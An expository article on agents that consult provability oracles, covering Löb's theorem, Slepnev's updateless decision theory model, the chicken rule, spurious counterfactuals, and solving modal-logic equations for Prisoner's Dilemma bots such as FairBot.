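# Agents with provability oracles: what they can prove about each other, and when they cooperate

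## The question and the logic it needs

A provability oracle is an idealised device that always answers correctly whether a given statement has a proof in some fixed formal theory. Decision theorists use such oracles to study agents that reason about one another. In the simplest case, two computer programs must each choose an action, and what each earns depends on both choices. Each program can read the other's source code and ask the oracle whether a statement such as "the other program will cooperate" is provable. The question is whether either program can use the oracle to establish what the other will do.

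The model goes back to Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Slepnev credited the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent picks the output of its own algorithm that has the best logical consequences. The most studied game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs below stay the same throughout, with the first player's listed first.

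| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, each program's action can depend on the other's text. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then renaming one variable in the opponent would end cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted agents that cooperate without needing identical code and that still never cooperate with an opponent who defects.

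Running the other program to see what it does fails for a different reason. If A simulates B and B simulates A, neither simulation ever finishes, so Arbital's *Modal combat* forbids the players to run each other and gives them an oracle instead. Even if a program computes for a million years and then cooperates whatever the result, anyone who reads the code can prove that it cooperates without waiting for it to finish. But the theory in which these proofs are written cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot rule out a situation in which the oracle answers yes to every question, and what the agents would do in that situation limits what can be proved about them.

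### Formal proofs and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory has axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a machine to check. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The theory here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the successor operation S, which takes each number to the next. Two of them are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These two are enough to prove 1 + 1 = 2, which is written S0 + S0 = SS0 in PA. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first replaces S0 + 0 with S0.

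General statements usually need induction as well. To prove that 0 + x = x for every x, we prove it for 0 and then prove that if it holds for x, it holds for Sx. PA has a separate induction axiom for every formula of its language, so it has infinitely many axioms. Proofs can still be checked, because recognising an induction axiom is a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

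PA is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. PA is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound theory must be consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound, because it may prove falsehoods without contradicting itself. Slepnev first used "inconsistent" for a theory that proves an agent will not take some action which the agent then takes, and changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. The false theorem makes the theory unsound, but the theory is inconsistent only if it also proves the theorem's negation. The arguments below assume that PA is sound, as does the literature on these agents.

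### Programs that mention themselves

PA's language has symbols only for numbers and operations on them, so it has to express statements about proofs as statements about numbers. To make this possible, Gödel gave every formula, and every finite list of formulas, its own code number. Checking whether the list with code x is a proof of the formula with code y is then a computation on numbers, and an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) can express it. "S is provable" becomes "there is an x such that Prf(x, the code of S)", which is usually abbreviated □S and read "box S".

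If S has a proof, PA can prove □S by checking that proof through its code number. A program can list the theorems of PA one after another, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it will ever appear on the list. If S has no proof, a search for one never ends, but the oracle can reveal that no proof exists. Slepnev assumed a halting oracle, a device that reveals whether any given program eventually stops, and used it only to learn whether such searches stop.

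An agent that asks about the consequences of its own actions needs a way to refer to its own code. It can do this by quining, in which a program stores a template of its code with one gap and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The result is the program's complete text, which it can put into a question for the oracle. The counterpart in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma, which states that for any property F that PA's language can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if the code of D has property F". The lemma yields only a provable equivalence, not sameness of meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the idea that D asserts something about itself. The equivalence is still enough to define agents, and *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) uses it to define an agent in terms of itself without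 circularity.

The oracle's definition still looks circular, because the oracle answers questions about programs whose behavior depends on its answers.

The oracle never has to run anything. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains that "the program with code p, which may call a halting oracle, halts and returns x" is itself an arithmetical statement, built in much the same way as for programs without an oracle. This statement is a finite string of symbols, and either some finite list of formulas is a PA proof of it or none is. That is settled before any program runs. The oracle reports whether a proof exists, and the program acts on the report.

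Suppose a program called Contrary asks the oracle whether "Contrary cooperates" is provable in PA, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. If PA proved that Contrary cooperates, the oracle would answer yes and Contrary would defect, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if PA is sound. There is therefore no such proof, the oracle answers no, and Contrary cooperates. If Contrary instead asked a truth oracle whether "Contrary cooperates" is true, either answer would be wrong. The provability oracle can answer correctly because "Contrary cooperates" is true but has no proof in PA.

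### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 ≠ 0. The arithmetical statement ¬□⊥, "⊥ is not provable", then expresses the consistency of PA and is usually called Con(PA).

*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:* if PA is consistent, PA does not prove Con(PA).

*Löb's theorem:* if PA proves "if S is provable, then S" (that is, □S → S), then PA proves S.

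The second theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. He considered a sentence H for which PA proves "H if and only if H is provable", and asked whether H is provable. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that it is, and that the same holds for every sentence S for which PA proves □S → S. Some agents discussed later cooperate because of this theorem.

Löb's proof needs three facts about the box, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out:

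- If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
- PA proves □(S → T) → (□S → □T), because joining a proof of S → T to a proof of S gives a proof of T.
- PA proves □S → □□S, which is the first fact carried out inside PA.

Suppose PA proves □S → S. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → S).

1. PA proves □L → □(□L → S), from the definition of L and the first two facts.
2. PA proves □L → (□□L → □S), by the second fact again.
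3. PA proves □L → □S, since the third fact supplies □□L.
4. PA proves □L → S, by the supposition.
5. That is the right-hand side of the definition of L, so PA proves L.
6. Hence PA proves □L, by the first fact.
7. Lines 4 and 6 give S.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Con(PA) is ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem with ⊥ for S, PA would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

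By Löb's theorem, PA proves □S → S only when it proves S. Many people find this perverse at first, because if PA is sound, □S → S is true for every S. Yet PA does not even prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3". A proof in PA therefore cannot generally go from "it is provable that the other agent cooperates" to "the other agent cooperates".

PA can confirm every "yes" the oracle gives, but it can never confirm a "no". PA proves that if ⊥ is provable, then every sentence is provable, and so that if some sentence is unprovable, PA is consistent. A PA proof that any particular sentence is unprovable would therefore yield a PA proof of Con(PA), and there is none. So when an agent cooperates because the oracle answers "no", a human who reads its code may be able to predict its cooperation even though PA cannot prove it. Contrary is such an agent, and its definition has the form of a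 sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* works out this general form, which implies that PA proves "Contrary cooperates" equivalent to Con(PA).

That calculation belongs to provability logic (GL), which adds one symbol, the box, to the ordinary connectives and whose laws are those of provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that if PA proves a general principle about provability that can be written in these symbols, then that principle is a theorem of GL. Unlike with PA, a program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, so, as *A primer on provability logic* notes, a computer can work out what agents of this kind do against each other.

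### Models in which the oracle always says yes

A *model* of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms are true, such as the ordinary natural numbers. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his later incompleteness theorems, says that PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so it has a model in which Con(PA) is false, that is, in which "PA proves a contradiction" is true. Such a model is called an *inconsistent model*. The name is slightly misleading, because the structure itself is not contradictory.

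In such a model, some element p satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of ⊥". It cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because PA proves of each of these that it codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves holds in the model. So p is a *non-standard* number, larger than all the ordinary ones. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, looked at which axioms this "proof" uses. PA proves the consistency of any finite selection of its own axioms, so no ordinary finite list of them can lead to the contradiction, in this model or any other. The list that p uses must therefore be non-standard too. Pruss then showed that it has to include items that are not axioms of PA, or even formulas, because seen from outside the model they are infinitely long. The "proof" satisfies the arithmetical description of a proof, but nobody could write it down or check it.

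PA proves □⊥ → □S for every S, so in an inconsistent model every sentence counts as provable and the oracle answers yes to every question. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether "1 + 1 = 3" is provable, defects if the answer is yes, and otherwise cooperates. The actual answer is no, so the program cooperates. But in an inconsistent model the same program defects, so PA cannot prove that it cooperates.

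Saying that PA is inconsistent is different from saying that PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. Nobody in this literature assumes the first, which would make the questions uninteresting because the real oracle would answer yes to all of them. The second is a theorem if PA is consistent, and all the difficulties come from it. To see the difference, consider the theory obtained by adding "PA proves a contradiction" to PA as an axiom. If PA is consistent, then so is this theory, by Gödel's second theorem. But it is unsound, because it proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ when none does, even though it also proves of each particular number that it does not code such a proof.

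Euclid's axioms without the parallel postulate do not prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, because a curved plane also satisfies those axioms. No such proof exists even if the surface we are measuring is flat. Similarly, a statement about an agent has a proof in PA only if it would also hold with an oracle that answers yes to every question, even though no agent ever consults such an oracle.

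PA's inability to prove Con(PA) is no reason to doubt it. Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own consistency, and stronger theories do prove that PA is consistent. The simplest is PA+1, which is PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. It proves that Contrary and the program with the question about 1 + 1 = 3 both cooperate. But Gödel's theorem also applies to PA+1, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

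## Specifying an agent that consults the oracle

Contrary acts on the answer to a single fixed question, but an agent that makes decisions has to compare what would happen under each of its actions. Such an agent is a deterministic program that will take only one of them, so "if I took the other action" has a logically impossible premise. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls such conditionals counterpossibles and discusses two ways of formalising them, one of which is proof search.

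The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* works by proof search. It is a program A inside a larger program U, the universe, which computes the payoff. A has the source code of both and takes three steps:

1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves that A does not take a. If it does, take a at once.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that PA proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If some action has no such number, give up. (The post has the agent "break down and cry".)
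3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which the post calls playing chicken with the universe. In a comment, Nesov dated his explicit version to April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Under this rule the agent, somewhat like Contrary, does whatever PA proves it will not do. If PA is sound, there is therefore no such proof, and step 1 never produces an action.

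The rule exists because the conditional in step 2, "If A takes a, then U pays u", is true whenever A does not take a, whatever u is. If PA proved that A does not take a, it would also prove the conditional for every u, including 0 and a million. A conditional that is provable only for this reason is a *spurious counterfactual*. If PA cannot prove that A does not take a, then assuming that A takes a leads to no contradiction in PA, so PA can prove at most one payoff for a.

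### The proof for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent A can take either box 2 alone or both boxes. Box 1 always contains 1,000. Box 2 contains 1,000,000 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take box 2 alone, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev's program U runs A once to fill the boxes and again to compute the reward. Let A = 1 mean that the agent takes box 2 alone ("one-boxes") and A = 2 that it takes both.

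*Lemma 1.* PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both implications follow from the code of U, without using the code of A, because the two calls to A return the same value.

*Lemma 2.* PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved A = 1 → U = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take an action that PA had proved it does not take, which is impossible if PA is sound. The same argument covers A = 2.

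So step 1 does nothing, step 2 finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for taking both, and the agent one-boxes.

Lemma 1 is a theorem of PA, but Lemma 2 is not, because it states that certain sentences have no proof in PA, and PA cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA. The full argument needs a stronger theory that proves PA is sound, and a reply under the post suggests "something like ZFC", the standard axioms of set theory. If the agent's own theory were ZFC, the agent would still one-box, but proving this would require assuming that ZFC is sound.

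A person analysing the agent can conclude that A = 1, but PA cannot prove it. If PA proved A = 1, it would also prove A ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would then apply and make PA unsound. The program "return 1" also solves this problem, but the same A works for many different universes without being told where its copies are. If someone scrambles the code of U, the agent still one-boxes as long as PA can prove the scrambled version equivalent to the original.

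### The choice between 5 and 10

Suppose an agent has no step 1, and its payoff is 5 if it takes 5 and 10 if it takes 10. For each action, it asks the oracle about possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first provable one. The first payoff it asks about is 5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10. The following derivation, adapted from Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), shows that the agent takes 5.

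1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of U.
2. So PA proves □(A = 5 → U = 5), and hence that the agent records 5 for taking 5.
3. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), since the agent takes only one action.
4. PA proves □(A ≠ 10) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), since a false condition implies anything.
5. PA proves that if □(A = 10 → U = 0), the agent records 0 for taking 10, because it asks about 0 first.
6. PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, since by lines 2 to 5 the agent would be comparing 5 with 0.
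7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

PA is sound, so the agent does take 5. The proved statement "if A takes 10, then U pays 0" is true because A does not take 10. The agent leaves the 10 because of this low estimate, and that choice makes the estimate true.

Lines 2 and 5 go from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof", so the order of the questions has to be provable in PA. Benson-Tilsen points out that such steps cannot always be available. If they were, the same derivation with the actions exchanged would prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. With the chicken rule, the derivation fails at line 6 because a proof of A = 5 would also be a proof of A ≠ 10, which would make the agent take 10.

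Slepnev gave a different example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, the supplier, checks it, and takes the action the proof shows to be best. The supplier searches for a proof of one statement, X: "taking the first action yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". The other action would yield 10. But if X has a proof, the supplier finds it, the agent takes the first action, and X is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10 even though the proof it checked is valid.

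That supplier is malicious, but Slepnev thought the same could happen by accident. If working out the payoff of 10 takes a long computation, a spurious proof that skips the computation can be shorter than the genuine one. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof before the genuine one, and checking its validity would not help, because the spurious proof is valid.

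### Which search orders are safe

The agent that took 5 had asked about 0 first, so a better order of questions might have prevented its mistake. Benson-Tilsen determined which orders prevent it. His agents have finitely many actions and no step 1. For each action, an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a known order and records the first provable one. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, choosing the one later in the list if there is a tie. The universe's payoff depends only on the action, and PA proves the true payoff of each action.

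Whatever the order, the agent records for each action either its true payoff or the first payoff it asks about. If a wrong payoff is provable for some action, the true payoff is provable too, so PA proves that the agent does not take the action. Every payoff is then provable for that action, including the first one on the list. The true payoff and the first payoff asked about for each action are therefore enough to calculate what the agent does. In the choice between 5 and 10, suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent takes 10 if there is a tie. The agent then takes 5 exactly when it asks about 0 first for taking 10 and about 5 or 10 first for taking 5. If it asks about 0 first for both, it takes 10, but records a spurious 0 for taking 5.

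Benson-Tilsen's main corollary is that only one kind of order guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first ask about a payoff at least as high as any possible one, such as infinity. PA can prove "if A takes a, then U's payoff is infinite" only by proving that A does not take a. If PA proved this, the agent would record infinity and take the action that PA had ruled out. Benson-Tilsen described playing chicken as "the only way to win" because this order is another form of the chicken rule.

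Another Löbian argument shows that no other order works. Take the action i whose first question is about the lowest payoff. Suppose this payoff is less than some possible payoff y, and that another action k pays y. If PA proved that the agent does not take i, the agent would record the low value for i and a higher one for k, so it would not take i. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take i, however much i pays.

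This can lower the agent's payoff only if action i can yield more than y, so the corollary has a small exception. Suppose 5 and 10 are the only possible payoffs and the second of two actions wins ties. An agent that asks about 10 first for the first action and about 5 first for the second also always gets the best payoff. The corollary holds as stated when there is no largest possible payoff.

### Reservations about the chicken rule

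Benson-Tilsen did not think his result made the chicken rule attractive, because an agent that follows it seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. And the rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. For these agents, the spurious counterfactual becomes the problem of conditioning on an event of probability 0, and the obvious analogue of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal. He took his theorem as "some small evidence" that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs cannot avoid limiting their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents who do not know them all.

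*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack and argues that spurious counterfactuals can get around it. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other. We might prove from brain scans that it will picture 5, without first proving anything about its choice. We can also prove that if it chooses 10, it pictures 10. Choosing 10 would then contradict what we have proved, so for any payoff we name, we can prove that the agent gets it if it chooses 10, even though we haven't directly proved that it won't choose 10.

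This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would involve picturing 10, then PA also proves that it does not choose 10. The oracle reports every provable statement, however indirect its proof, so step 1 detects this one. The objection matters for agents with a limited search, which may find the spurious payoff before the proof that would trigger the rule. The post's broader objection, that the rule prevents one kind of contradiction but doesn't define a correct counterfactual, is harder to answer.

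### What the designer has to choose

The agent could ask the oracle about itself or about a substitute. Benson-Tilsen notes that when the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could just as well ask what payoff U would give some other program that takes action a. This avoids spurious counterfactuals, but it fails when the universe contains a second copy of the agent. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed replacing the agent's own move in U with a fixed action. The reply was that, against a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would then be working out how its twin plays against a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. It would conclude that the twin defects against both, and would defect itself. If the agent instead asks about "A takes a", PA can derive the consequences for every copy of A at once.

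A designer can also have the agent look for lower bounds instead of exact payoffs. The agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) has no chicken rule. It searches for a limited time for proofs of "if A takes a, then U is at least u" and takes the action with the highest bound. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000, so the action the agent takes has a proved bound at least that high. Since PA is sound, that bound is true, and only one-boxing yields that much, so the agent one-boxes even if it also finds spurious bounds for two-boxing.

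The drawback is the time limit, which Slepnev disliked in earlier models because it is an arbitrary constant that cannot be determined from the universe program. Removing the limit also fails if there is no ceiling on the bounds the agent considers. Suppose PA proved that the unlimited agent gives up. Then PA would prove that the agent takes no action, and so would prove every lower bound for every action. There would be no highest bound, so the agent would give up. It follows by Löb's theorem that the agent does give up.

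Other suggestions under Slepnev's post were meant to keep exact payoffs without the chicken rule. One was to ignore any action that PA proves the agent will not take, and choose the best of the rest. But if PA proved that the agent takes some action, the agent would take it without comparing it with any other, which a commenter criticized as a kind of fatalism. Another suggestion was to have the agent act at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that this would work as intended only if the random choices of different copies were correlated, which is not very realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

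The order of the questions can make the chicken rule unnecessary, as Benson-Tilsen's theorem suggests. In Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, the agent goes through the outcomes of Newcomb's problem from best to worst. It first asks whether one-boxing provably yields the contents of both boxes, and one-boxes if so. It then asks the same about two-boxing, and two-boxes if so. Neither action ever yields the contents of both boxes, so a "yes" to either question would require a proof that the agent does not take that action, and the agent would then take it. The oracle must therefore answer "no" to both. The agent then moves to the next best outcome and asks whether one-boxing provably yields only the 1,000,000. The oracle answers "yes", so the agent one-boxes.

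This design is compact and easy to write in provability logic, but it needs a ranked list of outcomes in advance. *Third-person counterfactuals* also notes that modal UDT, an agent of this type, may lack enough information about the actions it does not take if it has no explicit chicken step. That is harmless if we care only about which action the agent picks, but not if we want to know what each alternative would have led to.

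Slepnev's agent also has to go through its actions in some order at step 1, but the post does not specify the order. For a single agent the order makes no difference, because step 1 never produces an action. It can matter between two agents that are not identical.

Finally, the designer must decide what the agent does when there is no proof. Slepnev's agent gives up, which allows the simple claim that if PA proves one action is best, the agent takes it. A commenter proposed counting an action without a provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would run, but was uncomfortable calling the result optimal when some payoffs have no proof, which often happens in games between different players. He hoped that the universes where his agent does not give up would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action determines the payoff, but admitted he had no strong argument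 for this.

Alternatively, the agent can have a default action. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the agent is a sentence A that is true if PA proves "A implies the desired outcome" and false otherwise. In the slides' example, the agent is offered chocolate, and A being true means saying yes. If saying yes brings chocolate, PA proves the implication and the agent says yes. If only saying no brings chocolate, the agent says no and gets it, provided that PA is consistent. With a default, the agent acts in every universe, but it takes the default action because the oracle reports that no proof exists, which PA can never confirm. Anyone else who relies on PA may then be unable to prove what the agent does.

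### Agents as formulas of arithmetic

In 2012 Nisan rewrote Slepnev's agent without any programs. A formula describes the world and gives a pair of payoffs, one for each player. The agent is another formula, with two inputs: the code number of the world formula and an index that tells it which player it is. Its value is C or D:

- If PA proves that the agent takes one of the two actions, it takes the other.
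- Otherwise, if there are numbers a and b with a greater than b such that PA proves that C pays a and D pays b, it takes C.
- In every other case it takes D.

The definition refers to the agent's own value, which the diagonal lemma allows. In the last line, the agent defects instead of giving up. C and D therefore have different roles in the definition, so Nisan had to check separately that the agent still cooperates with itself when the two labels are swapped in the game.

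Slepnev had assumed that PA is sound, but Nisan needed only that PA+1 is consistent. With the chicken rule, that is enough to ensure that PA never proves that the agent does not take a given action. Let x be the action that the agent checks first and y the other. If PA proved that the agent does not take x, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent takes x, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA proved that the agent does not take y, it could prove only that either the agent takes y or PA is inconsistent, because it cannot prove that the check on x came back negative. Combined with the proof that the agent does not take y, this would mean that PA proves its own inconsistency, so PA+1 would be inconsistent.

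Nisan first described a function behind the agent as computable, but corrected this after an exchange with a reader. If an ordinary program could compute the agent's choice, PA would prove what the choice is, and the chicken rule would then make the agent choose differently, contradicting the proof. According to Slepnev's slides, the formulas are equivalent to programs with provability oracles, so results about either apply to the other.

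### What Slepnev claimed for two players

Slepnev wrote that his proof for Newcomb's problem transfers easily to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players are the same program, PA proves that they act alike, so cooperating provably yields 3 and defecting provably yields 1. When asked about other opponents, he said that the post covered only identical agents and that he had no good solution for the rest.

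Slepnev had been just as cautious in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, where he warned that an agent trying to reason about a different agent in the same way "will fail miserably". In the comments on the 2011 post, a reader proposed testing Slepnev's agent against one that cooperates exactly when both players make the same move. Slepnev interpreted the second agent as cooperating if PA proves that the moves match, and sketched an eight-step argument that his own agent would give up and the other would defect. He withdrew the argument when the same reader found a fatal mistake in it. A comment in the same discussion described the case of different algorithms as "moderately difficult" and the case of different payoffs as very difficult, with "no foothold at all".

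## Calculating what two agents do

Slepnev's eight-step argument about two different agents looked convincing, but a reader found a mistake in it. Such arguments are easy to get wrong because every step must distinguish what is true from what PA can prove. For a large class of agents, we can use a mechanical method instead. We translate each program into an equation of provability logic, then solve the equations by filling in a table.

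### From a program to an equation

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation with a small example. A universe program pays 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 if it takes a2. The agent runs through three lines:

1. If PA proves "if the agent takes a1, the universe pays 10", take a1.
2. If PA proves "if the agent takes a2, the universe pays 10", take a2.
3. Otherwise take a2.

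Let A be the sentence "the agent takes a1" and U the sentence "the universe pays 10". PA proves U ↔ A from the universe's code. It proves A ↔ □(A → U) from the agent's code, because the agent takes a1 if the first answer is yes and a2 otherwise. Provability logic lets us replace a formula with a provably equivalent one even inside a box, so we can replace U with A and get A ↔ □(A → A). Since A → A is a tautology, PA proves □(A → A), and therefore A. The agent takes a1 and gets 10, and PA can prove this.

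If we swap the payoffs so that a2 pays 10, then U ↔ ¬A, and the agent's equation becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A), which simplifies to A ↔ □¬A. The agent takes a1 exactly when PA proves that it doesn't. The agent's action is harder to see from this equation, so we work it out with a table below.

In both equations, the letter A appears on the right only inside a box. A formula is *fully modalized* if every letter in it appears only inside boxes. The agent's formula has to be fully modalized because the agent cannot run the universe and can only check what is provable about it. The universe can run the agent, so its formula can contain A outside a box, as U ↔ A does.

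With more actions and outcomes, each action and each outcome gets its own letter. To find the formula for an action, the tutorial lists every possible pattern of oracle answers and runs the agent's code on each. The formula is true exactly when the real answers match one of the patterns for which the code returns that action. For instance, if a program asks whether p is provable and whether q is provable, and takes a1 only when the answer is yes for p and no for q, the formula for a1 is □p ∧ ¬□q.

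Slepnev's agent needs one adjustment, because in step 2 it looks for any number u such that PA proves "if A takes a, then U returns u", and provability logic cannot express "any number". The only payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are 0, 1, 3 and 5, so the adjusted agent needs to ask only about those four for each of the two actions. With the two questions of the chicken rule, there are ten questions in total.

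### Why the equations have exactly one solution

An equation in which a sentence depends on itself may have no solution or more than one. For example, no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p, and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p. Barasz and colleagues mention that an earlier approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, had this problem. Each strategy depended directly on the other player's output, and in many interesting cases the equations had several solutions or none.

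The difficulty disappears if the letters appear only inside boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Jongh and Sambin independently proved this in 1975.

*Fixed-point theorem:* if p appears in F(p) only inside boxes, then there is a formula H without p such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). If H′ is another such formula, GL proves H ↔ H′.

*A primer on provability logic* states the same result for several equations with several letters, which is the version we need for two agents. The solution H does not refer to itself, so the theorem removes the self-reference from the agents' definitions.

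Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves p ↔ F(p) and q ↔ F(q). If p and q were provably equivalent, then F(p) and F(q) would be equivalent, because the letter in F occurs only inside boxes. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). By Löb's theorem, it proves p ↔ q.

This argument works for any sentences of arithmetic, including statements about what a program does. If such a statement satisfies the equation, PA proves it equivalent to the solution H. Two agents written in different programming languages therefore provably act alike if they lead to the same equations, so renaming a variable can no longer end cooperation.

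### Solving the equations by ranks

The table has one row for each *rank* 0, 1, 2, .... We fill it in from the top:

- At rank 0, every box is true.
- At rank n, □S is true if S is true at every rank below n, and false otherwise.
- At each rank, the equations give the values of the letters from the values of the boxes.

Each row therefore depends only on the rows above it. For example, Contrary cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that Contrary cooperates. If c is "Contrary cooperates", the equation is c ↔ ¬□c. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* works out the same equation for Gödel's sentence.

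| Rank | □c | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

At rank 0 the box is true by definition, so c is false. At rank 1 the box is false because c is false at rank 0, so c is true. The box is false at every later rank for the same reason.

The table always settles, because each box can change only once, from true to false. With k different boxes, it must settle by rank k. We can stop as soon as two consecutive rows agree on every box, since their letters then agree too and every later row is the same.

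To read the finished table:

- PA proves a statement about the agents if the statement holds at every rank.
- The statement is true if it holds from some rank on.
- PA+n proves the statement if it holds at rank n and at every higher rank.

In each line, "if" also means "only if". So Contrary cooperates, and PA+1 proves this but PA doesn't. For the agent with the swapped payoffs, A ↔ □¬A makes A true at rank 0 and false from rank 1 on. This agent takes a2 and gets the 10, but PA cannot prove this either.

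We can also check the agent without a chicken rule that takes 5 instead of 10. The first payoffs it asks about are 5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10. At rank 0 both answers are yes, so it records 5 and 0 and takes 5. At rank 1 both answers are still yes, because at rank 0 taking 5 did pay 5, and "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" was true since the agent did not take 10. The agent therefore takes 5 again, and the same happens at every later rank. So PA proves that it takes 5, as the seven-line derivation with Löb's theorem also showed.

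For two players, we fill in both columns together. In an example from Arbital's *Modal combat*, a program called FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and the opponent cooperates if PA does not prove that FairBot cooperates. If f is "FairBot cooperates" and g is "the opponent cooperates", the equations are f ↔ □g and g ↔ ¬□f.

| Rank | □g | □f | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
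| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

FairBot defects and the opponent cooperates. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, but PA+2 is needed to prove that the opponent cooperates. Arbital's solution for g is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which agrees with the table, but the page mistakenly calls this formula arithmetically false. The false statement is f. The formula for g means that PA+1 is consistent, which is true if PA is sound.

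### Why the ranks give the right answer

The ranks come from a standard way of interpreting modal logic. A Kripke model consists of worlds with arrows between some of them. □S is true in a world if S is true in every world to which an arrow leads from there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true in every world of every finite model with two properties. No arrow leads from a world back to itself, and whenever arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, another leads from u to w.

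The rank of a world is the length of the longest path of arrows that starts there. No arrows leave a world of rank 0, so every box is true there because there is no world where its content could fail. Arrows from a world of rank n lead only to worlds of lower rank, and to at least one world of each lower rank. Working up from rank 0, we find that all worlds of the same rank agree on what the agents do, even if they belong to different models. A chain with one world of each rank can therefore replace all the models. *Modelling of logical systems by means of their fragments* (2025) expresses this in terms of two logics, showing that GL and GL.3, the logic of models whose worlds form a line, prove the same formulas without letters.

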